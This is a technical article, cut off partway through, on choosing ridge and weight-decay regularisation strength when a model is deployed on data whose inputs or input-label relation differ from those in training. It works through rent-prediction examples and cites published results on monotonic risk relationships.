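# Choosing regularisation strength for models that will face a different data distribution

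## What is being chosen, and three claims about monotonicity

Regularisation is any method that keeps a statistical model from following its training data too closely. The most common form minimises the sum of the average error on the training examples and a penalty that grows with the size of the model's coefficients. The regularisation strength λ sets the weight of the penalty. Practitioners cannot choose λ by minimising training error, because among non-negative values that error is always lowest at λ = 0. They therefore try several values and keep the one with the smallest error on held-out examples, which usually come from the same source as the training set. When the model is then used on data from a different source (another hospital, a later year, a new camera), the chosen λ may be too large or too small.

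### Risk, penalty and the usual U-shape

Take n training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, a linear model with coefficient vector β, and a loss ℓ that measures the error of one prediction. The fitted coefficients are

$$\hat\beta_\lambda=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,\,x_i^\top\beta)\;+\;\lambda\,\|\beta\|_2^2 .$$

The average loss is called the empirical risk, and the sum of squared coefficients is called the penalty. When the loss is squared error, this is ridge regression, scaled as in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024).

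Risk is the expected error of a fixed, trained model on fresh data. Let P be the distribution that produced the model's training data and Q the distribution of the data it is used on. In-distribution risk is expected error on P, and out-of-distribution risk is expected error on Q.

As λ grows from zero, in-distribution risk usually falls and then rises, because λ trades one kind of error for another. Shrunken coefficients are too small on average, and that systematic error is bias. They also vary less from one training set to the next, and that scatter is variance. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, write both out for ridge regression. They split the training inputs into perpendicular directions, where $\sigma_j^2$ measures how much the inputs vary along direction j, $\theta_j$ is the true coefficient along it, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of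 the noise in the labels. Ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised fit along direction j by $\sigma_j^2/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$, a factor near 1 where the inputs vary a lot and near 0 where they hardly vary. Summed over the training inputs, the two errors are

$$\text{bias}^2=\sum_j\left(\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_j\theta_j}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\right)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\varepsilon^2\sum_j\left(\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\right)^2 .$$

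(Their λ weighs the penalty against summed rather than average error, a difference that matters below.) Half the slope of the total, as λ changes, is

$$\sum_j\frac{\sigma_j^4\,(\lambda\theta_j^2-\varepsilon^2)}{(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)^3}.$$

At λ = 0 every term is negative if the labels contain any noise, so a small penalty lowers the error. If every $\theta_j$ is non-zero, every term is positive once λ exceeds the largest ratio $\varepsilon^2/\theta_j^2$, so increasing λ further raises the error. Between these two values, the slope can cross zero more than once. Timmermans and Alvarez found occasional extra local minima in synthetic data, but the error at the strength their algorithm returned never differed from the global minimum by more than one part in ten thousand.

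These formulas evaluate the model on the training inputs with fresh noise. On new inputs, when there are more features than examples, the U-shaped error curve can shift towards smaller λ. Patil and colleagues give conditions under which even the in-distribution optimum is negative. A negative λ rewards large coefficients instead of penalising them, and the ridge solution is still well defined if λ is not too far below zero.

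### Two ways for the data to change

Suppose a letting agency predicts rent from floor area, age and distance to the nearest station. It fits the model in a district of small old flats and uses it in a district of large new ones, where tenants pay the same for each extra square metre. This is covariate shift, because the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. Regression shift is a change in that relation. It occurs if, five years later in the same district, many tenants work from home and pay less to be near the station, so the same flat has a different expected rent. Real deployments often combine the two shifts.

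The distinction is less sharp for a linear model. If rent rises with floor area along a curve, the best straight line through small flats has a different slope from the best line through large ones, so a pure covariate shift also changes the best linear coefficients. Patil and colleagues define the shifts in their theorems in terms of the covariance of the inputs, the best linear coefficients and the noise level.

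### Three claims that sound alike

Discussions of "monotonicity" under distribution shift run together three statements:

1. The penalty claim: out-of-distribution risk rises with λ.
2. The ranking claim: as λ varies, out-of-distribution risk rises with in-distribution risk.
3. The data claim: out-of-distribution risk at the best λ improves steadily as the training set grows.

A model with a single feature is enough to distinguish the three claims. Suppose the training inputs have mean square 1, the true coefficient is 2, and its unpenalised estimate has variance 1. Ridge regression divides that estimate by 1 + λ. The table gives the expected squared prediction error, excluding label noise, on P and three versions of Q.

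| λ | P | Q: mean square of inputs doubles | Q: true coefficient drops to 1 | Q: true coefficient rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 6.40 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 10.40 |
| very large | 4.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 16.00 |

The penalty claim is false in general. If it were true, the smallest λ that keeps the computation stable would be the right one for any new environment, and nobody would need to tune it. When only the spread of the inputs changes, error on Q falls until λ = 0.25 and then rises. When the coefficient drops to 1, the error keeps falling until λ = 1.5. Of these cases, only the one where the coefficient rises fits the claim. The best λ is then −0.375, because the coefficient is already smaller in the training data than in Q and any shrinkage widens the gap. Patil and colleagues plot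 a similar case with many features, where the test coefficients are twice the training ones and there are half as many features as examples, and the best λ is again negative.

The opposite rule, that a shift always calls for more penalty, is also false. Patil and colleagues changed the test distribution of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by leaving out particular digits. The best λ fell from 1.03 with every digit present to 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s.

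If the ranking claim holds, a practitioner can tune λ on held-out training data and use the best value on Q without any labels from Q. The risk relation is the curve traced by the pair (in-distribution risk, out-of-distribution risk) as λ varies, and the claim is that this curve is always increasing. Neither risk has to be monotonic in λ. In the column with more widely spread inputs, both errors fall and then rise together, so the pair moves down a straight line and then back up it. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) reports the same behaviour in simulated ridge regressions with 1,000 examples and 800 features. The sweep of λ ran past the minimum, and the points stayed close to the line.

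LeJeune and colleagues prove that "monotonic risk relationships" hold in this sense for ridge-penalised linear models under covariate shift, with conditions on how the shift relates to the signal (the vector of true coefficients). The claim can fail badly outside such conditions. In the table, when the coefficient drops to 1, moving λ from 0.25 to 1.5 doubles the error on P and cuts the error on Q to a fifth. A practitioner who tuned on P would choose 0.25 and get an error of 1.00 on Q, when 1.5 would have given 0.20.

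A simplification in the same paper may help explain why people confuse the penalty claim with the ranking claim. LeJeune and colleagues begin with unlimited training data. In their easiest case, where the training inputs cover every direction in which the true coefficients lie, both risks equal a constant plus a multiple of $(\lambda/(1+\lambda))^2$. There is no variance to reduce, so a penalty can only add bias, and both risks rise with λ and therefore with each other. With finite training data there is variance to reduce, so the penalty claim fails, but the ranking claim can still hold.

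The data claim compares one training set with a larger one, each used with its own best λ. Under this claim, more training examples from P will not make the model worse on Q, provided λ is retuned. It does not help choose between two strengths on the data at hand. In the single-feature model, four times as many examples lower the best attainable error from 0.80 to 0.24 on P, from 0.20 to 0.06 when the coefficient drops, and from 3.20 to 0.94 when it rises. Patil and colleagues prove a general version for ridge regression in the limit of many features and many examples, under arbitrary covariate and regression shift.

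The best λ in that theorem is the one that minimises risk on Q. The practitioner normally cannot observe this risk, and Patil and colleagues leave open how to find that λ from data. The guarantee does not hold for a fixed λ, since they show that the risk then need not fall steadily with more data, even when P and Q are the same.

### Why strengths from different sources do not compare

Two papers that both use a λ of 0.1 may have effective regularisation strengths that differ by a factor of thousands. The largest discrepancy arises when one paper sums the loss over examples and the other averages it. A summed loss grows with the number of examples but the penalty does not, so the same λ regularises less as the data set grows.

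The Python library scikit-learn uses the name `alpha` for both conventions. In `Ridge`, `alpha` multiplies a penalty added to the summed squared error, while in `ElasticNet`, which can mix squared and absolute-value penalties, the loss is averaged. With 10,000 examples, `alpha = 1` corresponds to λ = 0.0001 in `Ridge` and to λ = 1 in `ElasticNet` set to use only the squared penalty.

Classifiers often use an inverse parameter C, so a smaller C means stronger regularisation. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* deprecates C from version 1.10 and replaces it with an `alpha` equal to 1/C. The ridge routine's `alpha` corresponds to 1/(2C), so the two `alpha` parameters differ by a factor of two.

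| Source | Objective or update | λ in "average loss + λ × penalty" |
|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | average squared error + λ‖β‖² | λ |
| Timmermans and Alvarez | summed squared error + λ‖β‖² | λ/n |
| LeJeune and colleagues, general theorem | summed loss + (λ/2)‖β‖² | λ/(2n) |
| scikit-learn, ridge | summed squared error + alpha‖β‖² | alpha/n |
| scikit-learn, elastic net with squared penalty only | half the average squared error + (alpha/2)‖β‖² | alpha |
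| scikit-learn, logistic regression | average log loss + ‖β‖²/(2nC) | 1/(2nC) |
| Plain gradient descent with weight decay w and learning rate η | multiply weights by 1 − w, then take a gradient step | w/(2η) |

Even these conversions assume inputs on the same scale. LeJeune and colleagues give each input a variance of order 1/d, where d is the number of features, so converting their regularisation strength to its equivalent for inputs of unit variance means multiplying it by d.

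The summed convention also distorts cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. As scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs* notes for support vector machines, the training folds contain fewer examples than the full set, and this influences the value of C that the search selects. In five-fold cross-validation, each fit uses 80% of the data, so refitting on all of it with the selected `alpha` effectively cuts λ by a fifth.

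For neural networks, no single constant converts weight decay into a squared penalty, because the conversion depends on the learning rate. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each training step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that for plain stochastic gradient descent (small steps down the gradient of the loss on random batches), this is the same as a squared penalty with strength proportional to that fraction divided by the learning rate. Halving the learning rate without changing the decay therefore doubles the equivalent penalty.

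They prove that no penalty coefficient reproduces weight decay for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the past size of its gradients. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW, which is Adam with decoupled weight decay, applies the shrinkage outside that rescaling. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adds that the penalty and weight decay are not equivalent even for gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps.

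Even among users of AdamW, λ has two meanings. Loshchilov and Hutter keep the learning rate out of the decay term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies λ by the learning rate and gives 0.1 as a typical λ for training language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, this shrinks the weights by 0.00003 of their value per step, so the equivalent λ in the original formula is 0.00003. In Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments, the best decay also depended on training length, and was smaller for runs with more updates.

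### The order of the decisions

Someone who has to set λ before deployment does best to work out, before choosing a search grid, whether the inputs will change, their relation to the label will change, or both. This usually requires knowledge of how the data arose, because unlabelled inputs from Q can reveal a covariate shift but not a regression shift.

The practitioner can then often predict whether to use a larger or smaller penalty than the one that works best on P. If a coefficient will weaken in use, that is a reason to penalise more, and if it will strengthen, that is a reason to penalise less. This prediction helps decide which validation data to trust. Held-out examples from P are enough where the ranking claim is plausible. Elsewhere, the practitioner needs whole sources of data left out of training, or some labelled examples from Q.

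A sweep over λ doesn't mean much until then. The search and the final fit should use the same scaling convention for λ, and the selected value should be compared with its neighbours on any available labelled data from Q. If the selected value is at the edge of the grid, the best value may lie outside it. This applies even when the edge is zero, because scikit-learn's ridge routine doesn't accept a negative `alpha` and the best value may be negative.

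## Predicting whether a shift calls for more or less regularisation

A shift can change the best λ in two ways, by changing how much each coefficient matters for prediction and by changing the coefficients themselves. Ridge regression with uncorrelated features is simple enough to show both effects by hand. The worked example below is an original calculation using standard components, not a published result.

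### Uncorrelated features, solved by hand

Suppose that in a training set of n examples every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two features are correlated. The labels follow a linear model with true coefficients $\beta_j$ and noise of variance σ². Without a penalty, least squares estimates each coefficient with no bias and with variance σ²/n. Ridge regression multiplies every one of these estimates by the same shrinkage factor, a = 1/(1 + λ). The expected squared error of coefficient j is therefore

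$$(1-a)^2\beta_j^2+a^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{\lambda^2\beta_j^2+\sigma^2/n}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

Under covariate shift, feature j has a different variance on Q; call it $t_j$. The more a feature varies, the more an error in its coefficient costs, in proportion to $t_j$. If the features still have mean 0 and no correlation on Q, the excess risk (expected squared error beyond the label noise) is

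$$E_Q(\lambda)=\sum_j t_j\,\frac{\lambda^2\beta_j^2+\sigma^2/n}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

Setting every $t_j$ to 1 gives the excess risk on P. The slope of $E_Q$ is

$$\frac{2\left(\lambda\sum_j t_j\beta_j^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_j t_j\right)}{(1+\lambda)^3},$$

which changes sign only once, from negative to positive, at

$$\lambda_Q=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_j t_j}{\sum_j t_j\beta_j^2}.$$

For a model with feature j alone, $t_j$ cancels and the best strength is $\sigma^2/(n\beta_j^2)$, so a weaker coefficient needs more shrinkage, however widely the feature varies. When all the features share a single λ, $1/\lambda_Q$ is the average of the single-feature values of 1/λ, weighted by $t_j$, and the shift changes only the weights.

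Suppose the rent model has two features, floor area with a coefficient of 1 and storey with a coefficient of 0.1, and σ²/n is 0.01. The best λ would be 0.01 for floor area alone and 1 for storey alone. The agency might use the model in a district of tower blocks, where flats are almost identical in size but are on widely different storeys, so t = (0.01, 4). Or it might use it in a district of houses that vary widely in size but are all close to the ground, so t = (4, 0.01).

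| λ | Excess risk on P, t = (1, 1) | Towers, t = (0.01, 4) | Houses, t = (4, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0401 | 0.0401 |
| 0.0100 (best for houses) | 0.0197 | 0.0393 | 0.0397 |
| 0.0198 (best on P) | 0.0196 | 0.0386 | 0.0401 |
| 0.802 (best for towers) | 0.2062 | 0.0223 | 0.8047 |
| very large | 1.0100 | 0.0500 | 4.0001 |

Raising λ from 0.0198 to 0.802 increases the model's excess risk on P from 0.0196 to 0.206, but reduces it in the tower district from 0.0386 to 0.0223. Floor area hardly varies in the tower district, so the damage to its coefficient adds little error there, and most of the error comes from noise in the storey coefficient.

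The λ tuned on P gives an excess risk less than 1% above the best attainable in the house district, but 73% above it in the tower district. This is because floor area, which has the strong coefficient, already dominates the compromise on P. The tuned λ is 0.0198, close to the 0.01 that is best for floor area alone and far from the 1 that is best for storey alone. Giving floor area more weight can therefore at most halve the best λ, while giving storey more weight can multiply it by up to 50.

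### When a change in the inputs leaves the best strength alone

Comparing $\lambda_Q$ with its value on P shows that a covariate shift calls for more penalty if the average squared coefficient, weighted by the variances on Q, is smaller than the unweighted average, and less if it is larger. The size of the shift doesn't matter in itself, because multiplying every variance by the same number doesn't change the best λ. A shift also has no effect on the best λ if all the coefficients are equally large.

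A weaker form of that last condition is enough if the aim is to do well on average over many problems. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) treats the coefficients as random, with mean 0 and a common variance ν², and proves that the ridge penalty σ²/ν² (in the summed-loss convention) minimises the expected error at every left-out example, whatever the inputs are, so reweighting the inputs does not change the best penalty. In the rent example, a practitioner who knew that the average squared coefficient was 0.505 but not which feature was the strong one would choose 0.01/0.505 = 0.0198 for both districts. A covariate shift is a reason to retune only if the practitioner also knows something about which coefficients are large.

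That knowledge has to come from estimates, and estimated coefficients are too large on average. In the worked example, the expected square of an unpenalised estimate is $\beta_j^2+\sigma^2/n$. In the tower district, this makes the expected denominator of the formula 0.0901 instead of 0.05, and the resulting λ is 0.445 instead of 0.802. Timmermans and Alvarez show that the problem can be severe when there are nearly as many features as examples. With 500 examples and 450 features, in their data with a few dominant directions, a preliminary ridge fit gave a coefficient vector of length 5.4 when the true length was 1. A standard plug-in formula based on that fit gave a penalty of about 20, when the best value was about 450. The median test error was about 1.55 instead of 1.18, and label noise accounts for 1 of each figure.

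It is easier to predict whether a shift calls for more or less regularisation than to predict how much. The upward bias is σ²/n for every squared coefficient, so it adds the same amount to the weighted and unweighted averages and cancels when they are compared. In the rent example, the two expected averages for the tower district are 0.022 and 0.515, so we can safely conclude that it needs a larger penalty. When features are correlated, the errors in different coefficients are no longer equal or independent, so the bias is no longer guaranteed to cancel.

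### One strength for one prediction

In the most extreme covariate shift, Q consists of a single input. *Fridge* (short for "focused ridge") proposes tuning ridge regression for this case, for applications such as predicting one patient's response to treatment from gene expression. The method defines the best penalty for an input as the one that minimises the expected squared error of the prediction at that input, and estimates this penalty by plugging in estimates of the coefficients and the noise variance.

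In the worked example the best λ for an input x is

$$\lambda(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_j x_j^2}{\left(\sum_j x_j\beta_j\right)^2}.$$

The denominator is now the square of a sum, so contributions from different features can cancel. In the tower district, a flat whose floor area is 0.1 training standard deviations above the mean and whose storey is 2 above has a true value of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and its best λ is 0.45. A flat with the same floor area on a low storey (−2) has a true value of −0.1, and its best λ is 4.01. The noise in the two predictions is equal, but shrinking towards zero adds less error when the true value is close to zero. A tower district made up of these two flats and their mirror images, in equal numbers, has the variances in the table, and its best λ of 0.802 is a compromise between 0.45 and 4.01.

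The same formula shows the weakness of such fine tuning. If the plug-in prediction happens to be near zero, the estimated λ becomes enormous, whether or not the true value is near zero. For data with many features, *Fridge* uses an ordinary ridge fit tuned by cross-validation as the plug-in estimate, and reports a smaller average prediction error than cross-validated ridge on simulated and real data. These results are evidence that tuning for the inputs in hand can improve predictions, but we can infer little from them about regression shift, because the plug-in coefficients come from the training data.

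### A separate strength for each feature

If features require different amounts of regularisation, each can be given its own λ. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, allowed a separate penalty for each uncorrelated direction and found that the best penalty is the noise variance divided by the squared coefficient, or $\sigma^2/(n\beta_j^2)$ when the loss is an average. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, derive the same value for in-distribution risk when the features have unequal variances and the examples far outnumber the features. They note that the optimum does not depend on those variances.

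A set of penalties that is best for each feature separately is best for every weighting of the features, so it is best on P and remains best under covariate shift to any Q that keeps the features uncorrelated. In the rent example, penalties of 0.01 on floor area and 1 on storey give an excess risk of 0.0149 on P, 0.0201 in the tower district and 0.0397 in the house district. A single λ does no better even when retuned for each distribution, giving 0.0196, 0.0223 and 0.0397.

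Setting a separate penalty for each feature requires the true coefficients, which practitioners don't know. Hoerl and Kennard suggest starting from the least-squares estimates and iterating. This works well for floor area, where the coefficient is 1 and the standard error is 0.1. For storey, the standard error is as large as the coefficient, so the starting penalty varies widely with the estimate. An estimate of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.25, and an estimate of 0.05 gives 4. Separate penalties make most sense for a few groups of features whose typical strength is known from earlier studies.

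### When the coefficients change

Regression shift needs a slightly different calculation. Take a single feature with training coefficient β and test coefficient β₀. Ridge regression aims at aβ but the right answer is now β₀, so the excess risk, for a feature with variance 1 on Q, is

$$(a\beta-\beta_0)^2+a^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

This is a quadratic in a, with its minimum at

$$a=\frac{\beta\beta_0}{\beta^2+\sigma^2/n},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\beta^2+\sigma^2/n}{\beta\beta_0}-1 .$$

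With β = 1 and σ²/n = 0.01:

| Test coefficient β₀ | Best a | Best λ | Excess risk at best λ | At λ = 0.01 (best on P) | At λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 1.02 | 0.0025 | 0.2500 | 0.2600 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 1.980 | −0.495 | 0.0396 | 1.0297 | 1.0100 |

Choosing the wrong λ matters much more here than under the covariate shifts above. When the coefficient halves, the λ that is best on P gives an excess risk a hundred times the lowest attainable.

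The negative λ in the last row multiplies the least-squares estimate by 1.98, because the effect in use is twice the effect in training. The multiplier is slightly below 2 because scaling up the estimate also scales up its noise. The best λ is negative whenever β₀ exceeds β + σ²/(nβ), here 1.01, so the effect needs to be only slightly stronger in use than in training. The minimisation has a unique solution for any λ above −1, the negative of the smallest variance in the training inputs.

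At the other extreme, if the coefficient falls to zero, the best shrinkage factor is a = 0, which no finite λ reaches. The same is true if the coefficient changes sign, because shrinkage can bring an estimate to zero but not past it. In both cases, removing the feature is better than any penalty that leaves it in.

With several features, and with both kinds of shift at once, the same steps give

$$\lambda_Q=\frac{\sum_j t_j\left(\beta_j^2+\sigma^2/n\right)}{\sum_j t_j\,\beta_j\beta_{0,j}}-1 ,$$

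provided the denominator is positive. The two kinds of shift can reinforce each other. Suppose the storey coefficient falls from 0.1 to 0 while the floor-area coefficient stays at 1. If the variances are those of P, the best λ only moves from 0.0198 to 0.03. In the tower district, where storey accounts for nearly all the variation, it moves from 0.802 to 8.01. A change in a weak coefficient is a minor matter until the model meets data in which that feature varies a lot.

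Patil and colleagues derive a version of this risk for correlated features and any ratio of features to examples. Besides the usual bias and variance, their formula contains a term that multiplies the shrinkage bias by the change in the coefficients. For one feature in the worked example, that term is 2(1 − a)β(β₀ − β). It is positive when the coefficient grows, so shrinkage adds to the error, and negative when the coefficient weakens, because some of the shrinkage bias then corrects for the change.

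Under covariate shift the best λ is proportional to 1/n, so a hundred times as many training examples would lower it from 0.802 to 0.008 in the tower district. If the coefficient halves instead, the same increase in data lowers the best λ only from 1.02 to 1.0002, because the penalty mainly corrects a coefficient that is wrong for Q and does little to reduce noise. If the best λ on labelled data from Q stays large as the training set grows, the likely cause is a change in the relation between input and label, or a model of the wrong form.

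### When a larger penalty can only hurt

The worked example also shows when out-of-distribution risk does rise with λ throughout. Let the training variances differ too, and write $s_j$ for the variance of feature j on P. Ridge regression then multiplies coefficient j by $s_j/(s_j+\lambda)$. With unlimited training data there is no estimation noise, and the excess risk under covariate shift is

$$E_Q(\lambda)=\sum_j t_j\beta_j^2\left(\frac{\lambda}{s_j+\lambda}\right)^2 .$$

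Every term rises with λ or stays at zero, so the risk on Q never falls as λ grows. LeJeune and colleagues find the same behaviour in their easiest case, where all the training variances are equal. This also holds for unequal variances if the training and test covariance matrices share their eigenvectors, meaning that the data's components along some set of perpendicular directions are uncorrelated in both distributions.

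The result depends on all of its conditions. It can fail when the true relation is curved, because a covariate shift then also changes the best linear coefficients. It can also fail when the training and test covariances have different eigenvectors, because errors in different directions can cancel. For example, suppose the training variances are 1 and 0.01, both coefficients are 1, and every test input is a multiple of (1, −0.5). If the multiplier has mean square 1, the excess risk is 0 at λ = 0, 0.13 at λ = 0.1, and almost 0 again at λ = 1. The risk therefore does not rise steadily with λ, although no penalty beats λ = 0, because with unlimited data and a correct model the unpenalised coefficients are exactly right.

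Finite data brings the noise back. The contribution of feature j to the slope becomes

$$\frac{2\,t_j s_j\left(\lambda\beta_j^2-\sigma^2/n\right)}{(s_j+\lambda)^3},$$

and its sign depends only on whether λ is below or above $\sigma^2/(n\beta_j^2)$. Below the smallest of these single-feature values, increasing λ lowers the risk on every Q that keeps the features uncorrelated. Above the largest, increasing λ raises it on every such Q. In the rent example the two limits are 0.01 and 1, and no reweighting of floor area and storey can move the best λ outside them. As n grows, both limits slide towards zero, and the range of λ in which more penalty can only hurt expands until it covers everything.

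Hoerl and Kennard proved a special case of the lower limit. They measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients, and showed that its average falls as the penalty grows from zero to the noise variance divided by the largest squared coefficient. This distance equals the excess risk on a Q whose features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, whatever the variances in training. The founding theorem of ridge regression, that some positive penalty always gives a lower average error than none, therefore already covered one kind of covariate shift. The argument works term by term, so it extends to any other set of test variances.

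### More than one minimum

In the worked example, the risk has a single minimum in λ on every Q when the training variances are equal. When they are unequal, it can have more than one, even without a shift. Yilmaz and Heckel illustrate this with two features, one with variance 1 and coefficient 1.5, and the other with variance 0.0225 and coefficient 10. A λ of 0.0225 halves the coefficient of the low-variance feature, but halving the other coefficient takes a λ of 1. The total risk is the sum of two U-shaped curves whose lowest points are far apart.

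The table below shows the values of the slope and risk formulas for these features at an illustrative noise level of σ²/n = 2. The last column is a new calculation for a Q where the low-variance feature has half its original variance and nothing else changes.

| λ | Excess risk on P | Excess risk on Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.0235 (lowest on P) | 2.98 | 2.44 |
| 0.181 (peak between the minima on P) | 3.29 | 2.39 |
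| 0.687 (second minimum on P) | 3.19 | 2.13 |
| very large | 4.50 | 3.38 |

The penalty at the left-hand minimum is weak enough to keep much of the low-variance feature's coefficient, while the stronger penalty at the right-hand minimum suppresses that coefficient and removes noise from the other one. Moving from P to Q makes the right-hand minimum the lower of the two, which raises the best λ to about 0.80, more than 30 times its value on P. A variance cut of about a fifth is enough to cause this switch. So when the curve has two minima of similar depth, a modest shift can make the best λ jump instead of changing gradually, and a search limited to values near the in-distribution optimum would miss the new one.

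It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Timmermans and Alvarez found that the extra minima in their synthetic data made almost no difference to the error. But they measured only in-distribution error, and they drew the coefficient vectors in random directions, which seldom puts most of the signal where the inputs vary least. Stephenson, Frangella and colleagues (2021), in *Can we globally optimize cross-validation loss?*, studied the curve that a practitioner sees, the leave-one-out cross-validation error of ridge regression as a function of λ. On 50 examples from a real data set on red wine quality, the curve had at least two local minima, with substantially different values of λ and of the error. On 2,938 records of life expectancy, it had one minimum when the model used all 20 features, but often more than one after the common step of keeping only the leading principal components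 (the directions in which the inputs vary most).

These data had undergone standard preprocessing, which gives every feature mean 0 and variance 1. When features are correlated, this does not equalise the variances along perpendicular directions. Stephenson and colleagues prove that the cross-validation curve has a single valley if those variances are nearly equal, the training set is large enough, and a few conditions on the residuals and on unusually influential examples hold.

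The same shape occurs in neural networks. Yilmaz and Heckel trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting 20% of the labels. As they weakened the penalty, the test error fell, rose and fell again, and the network reached the same best performance in two separate ranges of λ. In such a case, in-distribution validation gives no reason to prefer either range, yet networks from the two ranges may respond differently to a shift.

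A search for λ before deployment should therefore cover several orders of magnitude and keep every local minimum as a candidate, not just the lowest. If the features that vary more in deployment have weak coefficients, or if coefficients are likely to weaken, the candidate with the larger λ deserves more attention. A few labelled examples from Q may be enough to choose between two candidates with very different λ, though far too few to tune λ finely.

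## When in-distribution validation ranks strengths correctly

For ridge-penalised linear models, LeJeune and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2024) work out exactly when in-distribution validation ranks regularisation strengths correctly. Their results cover both regression and classification, and data with about as many features as examples. Their counterexamples matter just as much when setting λ, because several involve routine choices, such as validating a classifier on its log loss.

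### A change of subspace, with unlimited data

In their simplest model, the inputs on P vary equally in every direction of one subspace (a plane within three-dimensional space, for example) and not at all outside it. The inputs on Q do the same in another subspace. The true coefficients β are the same on both, and the label noise has variance $\sigma_P^2$ on P and $\sigma_Q^2$ on Q. With unlimited training data, ridge regression recovers the part of β inside the training subspace, scaled by a = 1/(1 + λ), and sets the rest to zero.

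As λ varies, out-of-distribution risk is then a straight-line function of in-distribution risk if any one of these conditions holds:

1. One of the two subspaces contains the other.
2. β lies in the training subspace.
3. The coefficients are random, with equal mean squares and no correlation between them. The line then relates the two risks averaged over β.

The second case takes two lines to derive. The fitted coefficients are aβ, so their error is (1 − a)β. If $\beta_Q$ is the part of β inside the test subspace, the risks are

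$$R_P=(1-a)^2\|\beta\|^2+\sigma_P^2,\qquad R_Q=(1-a)^2\|\beta_Q\|^2+\sigma_Q^2 .$$

λ enters both only through $(1-a)^2$, and eliminating that factor gives

$$R_Q=\sigma_Q^2+\frac{\|\beta_Q\|^2}{\|\beta\|^2}\,\bigl(R_P-\sigma_P^2\bigr).$$

The slope is the share of the signal's energy in the test subspace. It cannot be negative, so lowering the risk on P never raises the risk on Q.

β has a part inside the training subspace and a part outside it. LeJeune and colleagues also prove that the line exists exactly when the contributions of these two parts to the label are uncorrelated on Q.

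The rent model shows what happens otherwise. Suppose one unit of floor area and one unit of nearness to the station each add one unit of rent. Every flat in the training district is equally far from the station, so the model cannot learn the effect of nearness. In the new district, each extra unit of floor area comes with one unit less of nearness, so every flat has the same rent. If the test inputs have a total variance of 1, the error without noise is $(1-a)^2$ on P and $a^2/2$ on Q, where $a$ is the fitted weight on floor area. The best λ on P is therefore zero. On Q, increasing λ always reduces the error, so zero is the worst non-negative value.

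If nearness lowered the rent instead, the error on Q would be $(2-a)^2/2$, and λ = 0 would be best on both P and Q. The error on Q averaged over the two cases is $\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\tfrac12$, which rises with the error on P, as the third condition implies. A practitioner with two features faces only one of these cases, but with many features such effects can cancel within a single problem. So before relying on in-distribution validation, it helps to list the features that hardly varied in training and ask whether they will vary together with features the model relies on in deployment.

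This first theorem helps little with choosing λ, because with unlimited data there is no variance for a penalty to reduce. The finite-data result is the useful one.

### Why the fitted model is scaled truth plus noise

The main theorem of LeJeune and colleagues lets the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together in a fixed ratio. Its other assumptions are these:

- The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. On P they have the same variance in every direction of the training subspace.
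- The labels depend on the inputs only through $x^\top\beta$ and independent noise. They can be numbers or classes.
- The true coefficients are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and light tails.
- The training loss is convex and does not grow too fast, and the penalty is the ridge penalty.
- The covariance matrices of P and Q share their eigenvectors, which rules out the problem with the station.

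Under these assumptions the fitted coefficients behave, inside the training subspace, like

$$\hat\beta\approx a\,\beta+c\,g,$$

where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise, and a and c are two numbers. LeJeune and colleagues derive this from an existing theorem on high-dimensional estimation, but a symmetry argument gives the idea. Inputs with equal variance in all directions look the same after any rotation, and so does the ridge penalty. The only special direction in the training problem is that of β. The part of the fitted vector that doesn't point along β is therefore equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to it, and in high dimensions such a vector is hard to tell from independent noise.

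The training loss, λ, the number of examples and the label noise affect the fitted model only by changing a and c, so two models with the same a and c have the same risk on P and the same risk on Q.

### Three numbers for the shift

Let $t_j$ be the variance of the test inputs along direction j, in units of the training variance. In the limit of many features, three numbers describe everything about the shift that matters for the risk relation:

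$$\kappa=\frac{1}{d_P}\sum_{j\in P}t_j,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\sum_{j\in P}t_j\beta_j^2}{\sum_{j\in P}\beta_j^2},\qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_{\text{all }j}t_j\beta_j^2}{\sum_{j\in P}t_j\beta_j^2}.$$

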